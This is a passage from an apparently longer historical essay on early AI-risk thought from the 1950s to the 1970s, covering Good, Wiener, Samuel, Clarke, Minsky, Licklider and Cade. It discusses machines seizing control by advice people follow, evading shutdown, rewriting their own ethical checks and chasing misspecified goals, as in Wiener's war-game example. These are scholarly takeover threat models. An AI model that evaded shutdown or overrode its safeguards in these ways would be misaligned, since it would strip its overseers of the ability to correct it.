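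The machine in this story first gains power without weapons, by giving advice that people follow because each piece seems reasonable. In 1962 Good had looked forward to this kind of influence, imagining machines that made political suggestions from impressive boxes. By 1970 he had noticed that such a machine would rule if everybody obeyed its advice. The story also shows how machines could gain the power to decide what happens to people, an explanation missing from the 1958 lecture.

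It still does not explain why everyone would die, since the machine executes only its opponents. Good goes further in another passage, where he supposes that the machines have taken over and that people have become "redundant and ultimately extinct". Here he connects loss of control, replacement and extinction, and states the outcome he had only hinted at with the word "redundant" in 1965. But the sentence begins with "if", and he gives no reason why redundant people would die out. Perhaps he thought that machines with no use for people would stop providing for them, or that people with nothing to do would have fewer children. Either would be a slow decline, unlike the extermination of 1958.

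Good was more interested in whether a world of machines would be worth anything. Their society would carry on in a complex way, much as in George Eliot's 1879 story, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting. It would be "a zombie world". Good gave this world a value of zero, which he argued was better than the value of many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

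Some readers will find this detached discussion of human extinction callous. It shows that Good had considered extinction as an outcome and tried to compare it with others, as a statistician would before making a decision, and that he didn't regard it as the worst thing that could happen.

Good was still hopeful about remedies in 1970. Besides the association, he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", which relied on computers to organise international cooperation. Julius Lukasiewicz, an early reader, noticed both sides of Good's position. In a 1974 paper that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he wrote that the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. He put the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper beside the "opposite possibility", and weakened "depends" to "may depend".

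By 1982 Good had reached the harder question of what a machine with good aims would aim at. Telling it to serve human beings, as he had recommended in 1958, leaves open what counts as serving them. He observed that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving the problems involved, and asked whether people must solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers.

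Docility raised the same difficulty. If people don't know what a good answer looks like, they can't easily tell an ethical machine from one that says whatever suits it. Good could reply that checking an argument is often easier than finding it. That is true in mathematics but much less clear in ethics, where people have had plenty of arguments to check and still disagree.

### Did Good change his mind?

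In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote playfully in the third person. He quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote, referring to the popular belief that lemmings follow one another over cliffs.

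Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. It came to light after Good's death, when his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy during his visit to Virginia Tech, where Good had taught since 1967. In the corrected sentence, Good must have meant that building the machine would probably lead to extinction. Taken literally, the sentence would mean that people cannot die out unless they build the machine, but a nuclear war or an asteroid could also kill them.

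Barrat, who had counted Good among the optimists until he read this, calls it a U-turn. There is a fair case that Good changed his mind. He opens the 1965 paper by recommending that the machine be built soon, and his 1962 essay mentions no catastrophe. In the 1998 biography he says that he "now" suspects something else, which suggests he had revised his opinion. Pendleton also remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. But when Barrat asked her for details, she recalled the writing of this biography, so her memory and the biography count as one piece of evidence.

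The dates of Good's texts support the case for continuity. He named extermination as a possible result in 1958, before he wrote any of the hopeful passages. In 1965 he said that the value of the machine might be negative, and in 1970 he wrote about a world without people. He was therefore not an optimist who discovered the danger late in life. The word "suspects" is also cautious, and there's no sign that he had ruled out a good outcome by 1998.

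Good may also have changed his mind about the world more than about the machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people have a 30 per cent chance of surviving if they build the machine. If nuclear war is so likely that they have only a 10 per cent chance without it, building it triples their chances, and "survival" is the right word. If the threat of war recedes and their chance without the machine rises to 90 per cent, building it cuts their chances by two thirds, which makes "extinction" the better word. Good could have changed the word without changing the odds he gave the machine, and his remark that he wrote the original sentence during the Cold War fits this explanation well.

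It can't be the whole explanation, because the reason Good gave in 1998 was that nations would compete, which concerns what happens once the machines are within reach. His later view also differs most from his earlier one on this point. In 1962 he thought the American and Russian machines would presumably join into one, which might open a way to world government. By 1998 he expected the same rivalry to stop anyone from holding the machines back. Virginia Tech reissued the opening pages of the paper in March 2005 with Good's original sentence unaltered, but a reprint of an old text is poor evidence of what he believed by then.

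## What did Norbert Wiener fear, and how was he answered?

In 1960, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a machine could do enormous damage just by working fast and having the wrong goal. It would not have to outwit anyone, unlike the machine in I. J. Good's 1970 story, which avoids being switched off by outwitting the people who guard its power switch.

Wiener entered college at 11, earned a Harvard doctorate at 18 and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. In 1948 he gave the name *cybernetics* to the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system compares its result with its goal and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

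Wiener was already worried about machines in the 1940s. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* quotes his book *Cybernetics* (1948), where he wrote that the new machines made Samuel Butler's idea of machine dominance "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". In 1949 he drafted an article for The New York Times, which did not print it at the time. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he predicted that machines would do what people asked rather than what people ought to have asked. The draft ends by saying that people can either be humble and live well with machines or be "arrogant" and die.

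### Too fast to correct

Wiener adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He began by attacking the belief that a machine can put out only what has been put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, who can change its course at any time, and they used the belief to dismiss Butler.

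Wiener's main counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they had escaped from their maker's "completely effective control". This claim is modest, because Samuel wanted the program to win and could still switch it off. He had lost only the ability to foresee and beat its moves.

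The danger comes when a machine like this is also fast. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does eventually. But they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. Unlike Good's argument, Wiener's doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people.

Wiener compared a person with a hand on the power switch to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but can't stand up because the body sends no signals about where the limbs are. The person at the switch may not know "until too late" when to use it, so the switch can fail even if the machine doesn't resist. Learning adds to the problem, because when a machine changes its own policy, its designer has less idea of how it reaches its conclusions.

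### The goal given and the goal meant

A fast machine that nobody can correct does harm only if it is doing the wrong thing. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It goes on making bottles that nobody will buy, and its owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner wanted profit and used output as a stand-in for it, but more output raises profit only while the bottles sell.

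Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes on a talisman for £200, and the wish comes true exactly as he worded it. An official arrives from the factory where his son works to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation.

Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This is an early description of what AI researchers now call a misspecified goal. Good advised in 1958 that machines should aim to serve human beings, but he did not write about the difficulty of defining such an aim until 1982.

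War illustrates excessive speed much better than the bottle factory, which is a poor example. Six months is plenty of time to look in the warehouse, and an owner who doesn't look has been careless.

### War games and the phrase "wiped out"

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. A checkers program learns from a record of games, but a machine for nuclear war could not learn the same way, because enough wars to teach it properly would probably leave "humanity already wiped out".

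In the article, Wiener uses the phrase to explain why there is no training data. The machine would have learned from hypothetical wars in which nuclear weapons, not the machine, did the killing. Out of context, the phrase looks like a prediction that machines will exterminate us. It does show that Wiener thought nuclear war could end the species.

The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them. Wiener warned that if the rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

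An invented scoring rule shows how this could happen. Suppose each side has 20 cities, and the machine gains 10 points for each enemy city destroyed and loses 5 for each city its own side loses. A truce scores 0. A war that destroys all 40 cities scores 200 − 100 = 100, so a machine that has learned to get the highest score will choose the war. If the penalty were 15 points, the same war would score −100 and the machine would choose the truce. But the designers would need to notice the mistake beforehand, since they couldn't test the rule in a real nuclear war.

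Wiener's warning here concerns national survival, and he doesn't go on to ask what would happen if both sides relied on such machines.

Wiener described a different danger when he compared machines to slaves. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but he argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. He wrote that as machines operate at a higher level, "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler of the dominance of the machine" comes nearer. He made the same comparison to slaves that year in the proceedings of a philosophy conference in New York, which *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes.

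Butler's people survive under the machines' rule, so the catastrophe in this passage is loss of control. Wiener had reason to take this danger more seriously than Butler's contemporaries did because, as Hong (2004) points out in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, he distinguished the industrial machines of Butler's day from those of 1960, which had "a certain degree of thinking and communication".

The comparison with slavery is the weakest part of the article. A slave who manipulates his master has wishes of his own, and Wiener doesn't explain how a machine would come to have any. The bottle factory has none and causes trouble by following its instructions too literally.

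### Samuel's refutation

The article made headlines, and Pessimists Archive reports that some of the coverage presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler. By contrast, a 1960 newspaper page reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* says that IBM's experts saw no threat from "electronic brains". IBM sold computers and had an obvious interest in saying so, but one of its experts was Samuel, whose program was Wiener's main example.

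Samuel's reply appeared in Science on 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He says that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argues that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

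The point about the will counts against Wiener's example of the slave, but his other examples don't depend on the machine having a will. The factory goes on making bottles because nobody has told it to stop. Wiener had himself said much the same as Samuel in his 1952 paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he wrote that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will.

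Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a program that has not been put in could mean that the results follow from the program or that the programmer foresees them. A person who writes a program for multiplication has, in a sense, put every product into it, but has not worked them all out. Samuel likewise wrote the rules that produced the winning moves, but he did not foresee those moves, or he could have blocked them. Wiener gave this answer himself in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), and added that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the program again after some further instruction. Samuel's claim is true in the first sense, but the danger Wiener described requires only that people don't foresee the results.

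Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also allow for the danger. The factory owner intends to make money and tells the machine to maximise output. From that instruction the machine derives smaller aims, such as keeping the furnaces running and ordering more sand. Each aim follows correctly from the rules, but together they bankrupt him. A war machine told to win on points could likewise derive the aim of striking first.

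Faced with Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people, some leading researchers were happy to accept that people are mechanical. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in Fortune, Burck (1964) reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer and that genes do the initial programming.

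### Must the maker stay on top?

Samuel remained confident, and in *Artificial Intelligence* Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". By 1964, according to Burck, he was arguing that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take more understanding than the machine itself will have. He concluded that people would have to understand more and more to build better machines, and that their ability to control the machines would grow with their understanding.

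Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. He thought too little was known about how the brain is connected to build a reasonable copy, and he put the chance of doing so at about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck also cites an estimate, from people he does not name, that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The article's own figures give a far smaller sum. Ten billion cells would cost $500 million, and at the stated average of 100 connections each, the connections would cost another $10 billion. Even at 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, or a millionth of the estimate.

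The lack of knowledge was a better reason for doubt than the cost, but it wasn't decisive either. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, that adjust their own connections during training. People built them without first understanding how the brain works, and still understand only part of what goes on inside them. So people can build a capable machine without the understanding that Samuel expected to keep its makers in control.

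### Wiener's last warnings

Wiener returned to the war machine in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book on cybernetics and religion that he finished in August 1963. He wrote that a machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if it means "the extermination of your own side", unless the definition of victory includes survival. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering using learning machines to decide when to launch their weapons. He offered no evidence for this, saying only that he knew of nothing to contradict it.

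Elsewhere in the book, Wiener writes that formal models of war may already be setting the policy for launching the weapons and "burning the earth clean", to make way for a new order with less human unreliability. This is the closest the book comes to the idea of machines replacing people, but Wiener is sarcastically mocking those he called gadget worshippers, who admire machines because they find human beings unreliable. He does not describe a machine civilisation taking over the empty earth.

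Wiener also discussed failsafe devices, which make a breakdown harmless, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. They protect people only from dangers that somebody has already recognised. He asked readers to suppose a danger that was "remote but terminal" to the human race, "involving extermination", which he said only a very careful study of society would reveal in time. He mentioned human extinction explicitly, but as a hypothetical, and he didn't say that machines would cause it. Two pages later he called overpopulation "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind at the moment".

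Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved while the machine was working. He wrote that he would hate to ride in an automatically steered car on its first trial unless it had a handle he could use to take over. For machine translation, he wanted an expert human translator to criticise and correct the output. This works well for translation, which can wait for the expert. It helps much less when a machine has to respond to a missile attack in minutes, which is where the danger is greatest according to Wiener's own 1960 argument.

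Wiener gave his plainest answers in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview of 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he blamed "intellectual laziness". If people proved less smart than the machine, he said, that would not be assassination by the machine: "That will be suicide." He described talk of robots taking over the earth as science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, "if ever".

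In the U.S. News & World Report interview, Wiener said that a computer with the wrong criterion could "win the war technically and destroy everything". The interviewer then asked whether machines could declare war and doom all mankind. "If we let them," Wiener replied, adding that they would not do so unless people created a setup that allowed it. He accepted that machines could bring about human extinction and meant it as a real prospect, although the words "doom all mankind" were the interviewer's.

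### Samuel looks back

In 1981 Samuel commented on Wiener's 1952 paper at the request of P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. In his covering letter, Samuel (1981) said he had found it very hard to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much. In his drafts he praised the paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In one version he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

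That charge is unfair to Wiener, who said in 1964 that people would have only themselves to blame for any trouble. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, also judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". No computer had started a nuclear war by then, but that is weak evidence about a risk that may be small in any one year.

Samuel conceded that computers had outgrown the limits Wiener had relied on in 1952. Samuel thought Wiener would have been far more worried if he had foreseen the new chips, which were expected to fit a million circuit elements on a square centimetre.

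### Learning without an explosion

Wiener did consider machines that improve how they learn. In 1960 he described several levels of game-playing machines. At the lowest level, a machine follows a fixed policy. At the next, it changes its policy in light of past games, as Samuel's program did. Wiener saw no definite limit to the levels machines could reach, an idea that resembles Good's account of procedures that improve other procedures. But he didn't expect machines to advance through these levels suddenly. He thought that, for a long time at least, the brain would remain better than the machine at some level, even if that level kept moving upwards.

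In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener outlined a way for a machine to copy itself. Small copying errors would pass to later copies, and he thought this could lead to a kind of evolution by natural selection. He presented the idea as a challenge to human pride, comparable to Darwin's account of our descent. He did not suggest that evolving machines would endanger anyone, and the machines in his chapter on nuclear war do not reproduce.

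Samuel, who dismissed the danger, came closer to Good's idea than Wiener did. According to Burck, he told Fortune that programs would one day instruct a machine to design and build "a second and more powerful machine", but he thought people would stay in charge because they would first have to show the machine how to do it. The disaster Wiener feared could happen without such a machine. A program that learned as Samuel's already did could cause it if people gave the program a badly written rule for victory and let it decide when to fire nuclear weapons.

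## What did popular futurists and AI researchers tell the public about humanity's successors?

Wiener and Samuel argued in Science, a journal for researchers. Far more people learned about thinking machines from popular magazines and from Arthur C. Clarke, the best-known futurist of the decade. His 1945 description of a worldwide network of communications satellites lent his other predictions some authority. In July 1961, Playboy printed his essay on the machines that would succeed humanity. Its title was "Machina ex Deux", according to *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke*, a page of reading notes. The essay became "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*.

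### "The Obsolescence of Man"

Clarke begins with ape-like creatures that started using sticks and stones about a million years ago. Tool use favoured those that could stand upright and use their hands well, so their descendants slowly became *Homo sapiens*, and the first tool users died out. Clarke concludes that tools invented man. He expects the cycle to repeat, but with the computer itself replacing humans rather than changing their descendants, and writes that "the machine is going to take over".

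In *Quotes*, Arsov (2025) reproduces long extracts from the 1999 version of the chapter, and his notes on changes from the 1962 text list only updated examples and asides. Clarke's reasons for expecting machines to win are mostly about engineering. He says that electronic parts were already far faster than brain cells, and that living tissue is a poor building material, since no engineer would choose to make a camera out of water and jelly, as evolution did with the eye. He also quotes Wiener's 1960 article and adds that even machines less intelligent than people might escape control by sheer speed.

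His other main reason is space. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, he writes, the part where people could live without protection would be about the size of an atom. Machines tolerate cold and vacuum, and they can last through journeys of centuries. This is a good reason to expect machines to explore most of the universe, but it doesn't explain why people should disappear from Earth, which suits them.

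Clarke says the question of what will become of people is not very important, except to people. He expects a brief golden age of partnership between people and machines. People may then merge with the machines, replacing one organ after another until the remaining living part becomes a hindrance and must be removed. Or humanity may end up as a "pampered specimen in some biological museum", which could be the whole Earth. He says we have "nothing to regret, and certainly nothing to fear", and asks why a species should expect to be immortal when no individual is.

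Clarke therefore predicts humanity's replacement in this chapter, and accepts its extinction without quite predicting it. The ape-men in his comparison did die out, and he says machines may one day think humanity off the face of the Earth, but the people in his museum are alive and well fed. Forty years later, in *Tomorrow's Explorers*, Clarke (2003) retold the story of the ape-men in nearly the same words and added that our tools may lead to "the extinction, or the rendering into irrelevance," of our own species.

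It is also unclear how firmly he meant the forecast. He says in the book's introduction that he is marking out the limits of possible futures and that his chapters contradict one another. But "is going to take over" is a strong phrase for something merely possible, and he repeated the prediction for the rest of his life.

Clarke dismisses the idea of hostile machines as absurd because he thinks more intelligent beings are more cooperative. His own comparison of people facing the machines to Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* weakens this argument, since the Neanderthals died out. Even a friendly machine might not be safe, since Wiener had shown that a machine can do great harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction.

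Clarke's argument doesn't depend on machines that design better machines, because people could make every improvement themselves and still end up with a successor. He says that engineers have already worked out the principles of self-reproducing machines, but he uses this to show that living things will soon lose one of their advantages.

Clarke also made the forecast on BBC television in 1964. According to a summary in the online discussion *Future of AI by Arthur C. Clark, ca. 1964*, he predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence. He described a future device that would record information directly onto the brain, and he told viewers that people should consider it a privilege to be stepping stones to something higher.

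Michael Crichton, later the author of *Jurassic Park*, reviewed Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* for Harvard's student newspaper without mentioning its prediction that machines will replace us. His review, *The Shape of the Future*, lists immortality, artificial life and meetings with aliens among Clarke's predictions, and discusses satellite television at some length. He thought Clarke wasn't always serious. Playboy itself published the opposite view to Clarke's in October 1967, in an article that Boing Boing's *Computers' limitations, as seen in 1967* (2009) reproduces in part. Its author called stories about superintelligent machines taking over the world "all nonsense", arguing that a computer only produces numbers on order.

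### "The Mind of the Machine"

Fourteen months later, Clarke in effect replied to that article in the same magazine. His December 1968 Playboy essay, which quotes Good on playing with fire, adds the idea missing from "The Obsolescence of Man". Clarke flatly predicts that once machines reach real intelligence, there will be a "chain reaction" because they will rapidly improve themselves. A generation of computers may by then last only a few months, so within a few generations the merely intelligent machine will give way to the ultraintelligent one.

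Clarke took the term "ultraintelligent machine" from Good, along with his line that it would be the last invention people need make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Clarke was interested in the word "need". For most of history people have worked because they had to, and he thought the machines would force people to decide what their own purpose was.

He expected the skills of average and even superior people to be unsaleable long before the late twenty-first century. Gardeners, handymen and fishermen might keep their jobs for a while because the work requires dexterity and adaptability, but he thought specially bred apes might take even these jobs. Society would have to organise itself around "full unemployment". If nobody needs human labour, a natural question is how many human beings there should be.

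Clarke asks, "In an automated world run by machines, what is the optimum human population?" He notes that many equations have zero as a possible answer, which mathematicians call a trivial solution, but says that here zero would be "very far from trivial", at least from our self-centred viewpoint. He says the best number will probably be very low. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had told him there was no point in having more people than one could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke puts that number at between 10,000 and 100,000, then raises it to a million to allow for duplication and waste.

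The population could fall to a million without anybody being killed. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the 3.5 billion people of 1968 would dwindle to a million in about twelve generations, or some three centuries. Clarke also jokes about a quicker way. If the machines decided that more than a million people were an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150, though he hopes this won't be necessary. About one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on the usual IQ scale, so in 1968 such an order would have killed more than 99.9 per cent of humanity and left roughly 1.5 million people alive, close to his target.

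The passage is ambiguous because Clarke never says whose optimum he means. If people choose the number, a small population is a policy, which Clarke himself favoured. In a talk printed by the California Institute of Technology around 1970, he again hoped that the population would settle at a small fraction of its size at the time, without suggesting that machines would impose it. If the machines choose the number, people survive only as long as the machines want them to. Clarke moves from the first case to the second within a few sentences, without explaining why machines might choose zero.

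Still, the essay does link self-improving machines to human extinction, and it is non-fiction published in a magazine with a huge readership. Clarke describes machines that improve themselves until they run a world in which the right number of people may be zero. He presents the self-improvement as certain and the absence of people as possible. His earlier remark that people may be the "other animals" is weaker evidence, because people have wiped out some animals, tamed others and left many alone.

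Parts of the essay also read as a real warning. Clarke says people must think about their purpose while they "still have some control over the rules", and that in a few more years it will be much too late. He wants everyone on Earth to reach the level of the average college graduate within fifty years. Otherwise, he thinks, humanity won't have even a reasonable chance of surviving to 2200. But he offers this as a way to help people live with idleness, and doesn't propose any way of making the machines safe.

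He then describes one future that he thinks could work. People are rare again, probably nomadic, and live in mobile homes on a planet that has mostly gone back to wilderness. The machines have their own civilisation in the deep sea or in orbit, and the two societies have little to do with each other. Clarke compares these people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a larger society while rejecting much of its technology. He thinks the arrangement could last for many centuries. But the Amish are safe because their neighbours recognise their rights, so the comparison depends on the machines doing the same for people. Clarke doesn't show that they would, and he goes on to say that their goals will become incomprehensible to us.

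Clarke imagines that in the long run the machines may leave for the stars and let people have the solar system back. Or, he suggests, things may go as in a very short story by Fredric Brown, in which somebody asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer first makes sure that nobody can cut off its power, then answers, "Now there is." Clarke names Brown because journalists kept retelling the story without credit. Young retells it in a magazine article on computers, *The machines are taking over*, as a macabre joke among computer designers, just after quoting an expert who says that people will remain supreme "if they take care".

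In *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, Fehlinger (2001) told a mailing list that he still remembered the population passage from a magazine he had seen in 1968 or 1969. He had wondered whether he would be among the million, and doubted it even on a very good day.

In a talk from about 1970, Clarke said that ultraintelligent machines would probably exist by 2001 and that "all bets are off" once they arrive, as they would be if people made contact with aliens. He therefore set both possibilities aside and talked about food, satellites and the end of the city. A forecaster who thinks machines will make the future unpredictable has a reason to leave them out of his forecasts, even if he considers them the most important part of the future.

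### Minsky in his own words and in *Life*

The most serious quotation in Clarke's 1968 essay comes from Marvin Minsky, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of AI research. The original appeared in Scientific American in September 1966. Fifty years later, the magazine reprinted part of it as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, which includes several sentences on self-improvement that Clarke left out.

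Minsky thought a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement when it found one. Good had insisted on the second condition in 1958. Minsky saw no reason why a machine couldn't meet both. If it had a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but once people devised one with a real capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

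Minsky adds that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change human activities and aspirations, whether or not people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called that last phrase ominous. Minsky says machines will surpass people but leaves open who will be in charge. He doesn't mention anyone dying. The 2016 editors added the word "warning" to the title of the reprint.

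Minsky sounds far more alarmed in the 20 November 1970 issue of Life magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) describes a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a block and push it off a platform. The article quotes Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there will be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic.

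Darrach writes that people might lose control of computers once governments and armies depend on them for decisions that affect the survival of the species. Programmers can make a computer test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could, even without malice, write one that cancels the test. Researchers at Project MAC, MIT's computing laboratory, expected computers to design more intelligent computers, which would do the same in turn. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Minsky says. Darrach's article adds that switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off its food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind.

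Darrach concludes that a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defence could "destroy man's social order—or destroy man" if it put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky then says that once computers took charge, people might never regain control and would live only as long as the machines allowed. He adds, in his best-known line, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

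Taken at face value, this article connects self-improvement, loss of control and extinction more closely than anything Clarke wrote. Humans kept as pets would survive, but "if we're lucky" implies that worse could happen. There are reasons to be cautious about the article, however. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and presents a robot that understood about 100 words of English as something close to a person.

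Minsky may also have said things for effect. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the journalist John Horgan writes that when he went to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's asked him not to exploit Minsky's fondness for outrageous remarks. The associate advised Horgan to ask Minsky whether he meant an outrageous remark, and not to use it unless Minsky said it three times.

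Minsky had already written in a 1966 article that machines would improve themselves quickly and that people might not keep control, which supports the general drift of the interview but not the remark about pets or the three-to-eight-year forecast. The words about destroying man are Darrach's own, though he places them directly after an account of what Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed. It is safest to conclude that Life told its readers in 1970 that computers might destroy humanity, and that Minsky may have said something less definite.

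### Partners and mechanical ministers

Some writers conceded almost in passing that machines would eventually surpass people at thinking. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a paper for engineers, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) grants machines "dominance in the distant future of cerebration", meaning thinking. He says he concedes this to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. He was more interested in the period before then, when he wanted people and computers to work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, then added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

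People would set the goals in the partnership, "at least in the early years", but Licklider does not say who would set them later. The omission is more noticeable because he compares the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect, which stay together only while each needs the other, and he predicts that machines will eventually think without us. Butler had expected the same mutual need to keep people alive. Licklider predicts that machines will surpass people but does not say what would happen to people after that.

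MacGowan and Ordway (1966), in *Intelligence in the universe*, were more emphatic about the machines' abilities. In a sentence that Clarke quotes, they assert "without reservation" that general-purpose computers can think, by any explicit definition of thinking. Clarke calls the requirement that the definition be explicit "the joker", since people define thinking in so many ways. Even if the claim is true, a machine that can think would not necessarily surpass or replace people.

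C. Maxwell Cade's *Other Worlds Than Ours* (1967), which had come out in Britain a year earlier, makes a much fuller argument about power. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* attributes to him, Cade argues that only a major national effort could produce a machine with superhuman intelligence, and that a country that had spent so much would want to use it for its most important decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, but leaving it unrestricted would in effect give the machine control of the country. Even so, sooner or later some country would build one, because a nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the others. The rest would then have to either hand over power to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a country that already had.

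This works like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose, with invented scores, that two rival countries each rate governing themselves in peace at 3, dominating the other with a machine's help at 4, a world in which machines govern both at 1, and being dominated at 0. Each country does better by handing control to a machine, whether its rival refrains (4 instead of 3) or does the same (1 instead of 0). Both therefore hand over control and get 1, although both could have had 3. A treaty that each side could check would change the result, but Cade doesn't discuss one in the passage.

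Cade expects the process to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth, under "a single supreme central authority". He doesn't explain how several national machines would become one. In 1962, Good had imagined an American and a Russian machine merging and thought it might be a fine thing, but Cade saw an "awful dilemma". Cade describes loss of control as clearly as anyone in the decade, and his account doesn't require the machines to improve themselves or be malicious. People in his world state are subjects, but he doesn't say they will die out.

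### Why so many called it progress

Several of these writers were used to thinking about very long periods of time. Clarke wrote about space travel, and Cade, MacGowan and Ordway wrote about other worlds. Hoyle, an astronomer, observed that over the history of life "chemistry has gradually given way to electronics". His *Man in the Universe* (1966) calls the first living things entirely chemical and says that electronics became important when animals began to move around and had to process information. If nerves already count as electronics, a computer looks like the next stage of an old trend. A later essay, Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, says that our successors are "more likely to be made of silicon" than of flesh, and predicts that the new species will take about a million years to evolve.

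Nobody has to do anything about an event a million years away, but self-improvement shortens the wait from geological ages to a few generations of computers, each lasting a few months. This is probably why Clarke sounds calm in 1962 and more urgent in 1968, though he describes much the same successors to humanity in both essays.

The comparison with evolution is also weak because natural selection explains why one kind of creature replaces another without showing that the replacement is better or that the losers should be pleased. The comparison makes human decisions sound like a natural process. Nobody decided that *Homo sapiens* should evolve, but engineers, companies and governments decide whether to build computers and what to use them for. A warning treats these as decisions that people could make differently. In Life, for example, Darrach reports Minsky and Papert's view that people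 must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival.

Some researchers had a more considered reason for accepting a successor. They valued intelligence above the human species. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, told Darrach that he hoped people and machines could work together without conflict, but he knew which side he would take if they couldn't: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." Good's zombie world, also from 1970, suggests the obvious objection that a planet of clever machines that feel nothing might contain nothing worth being loyal to. Someone who holds Quillian's view could be sad about human extinction at the hands of more intelligent machines and still not see it as a reason to stop building them.

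## What did science fiction contribute?

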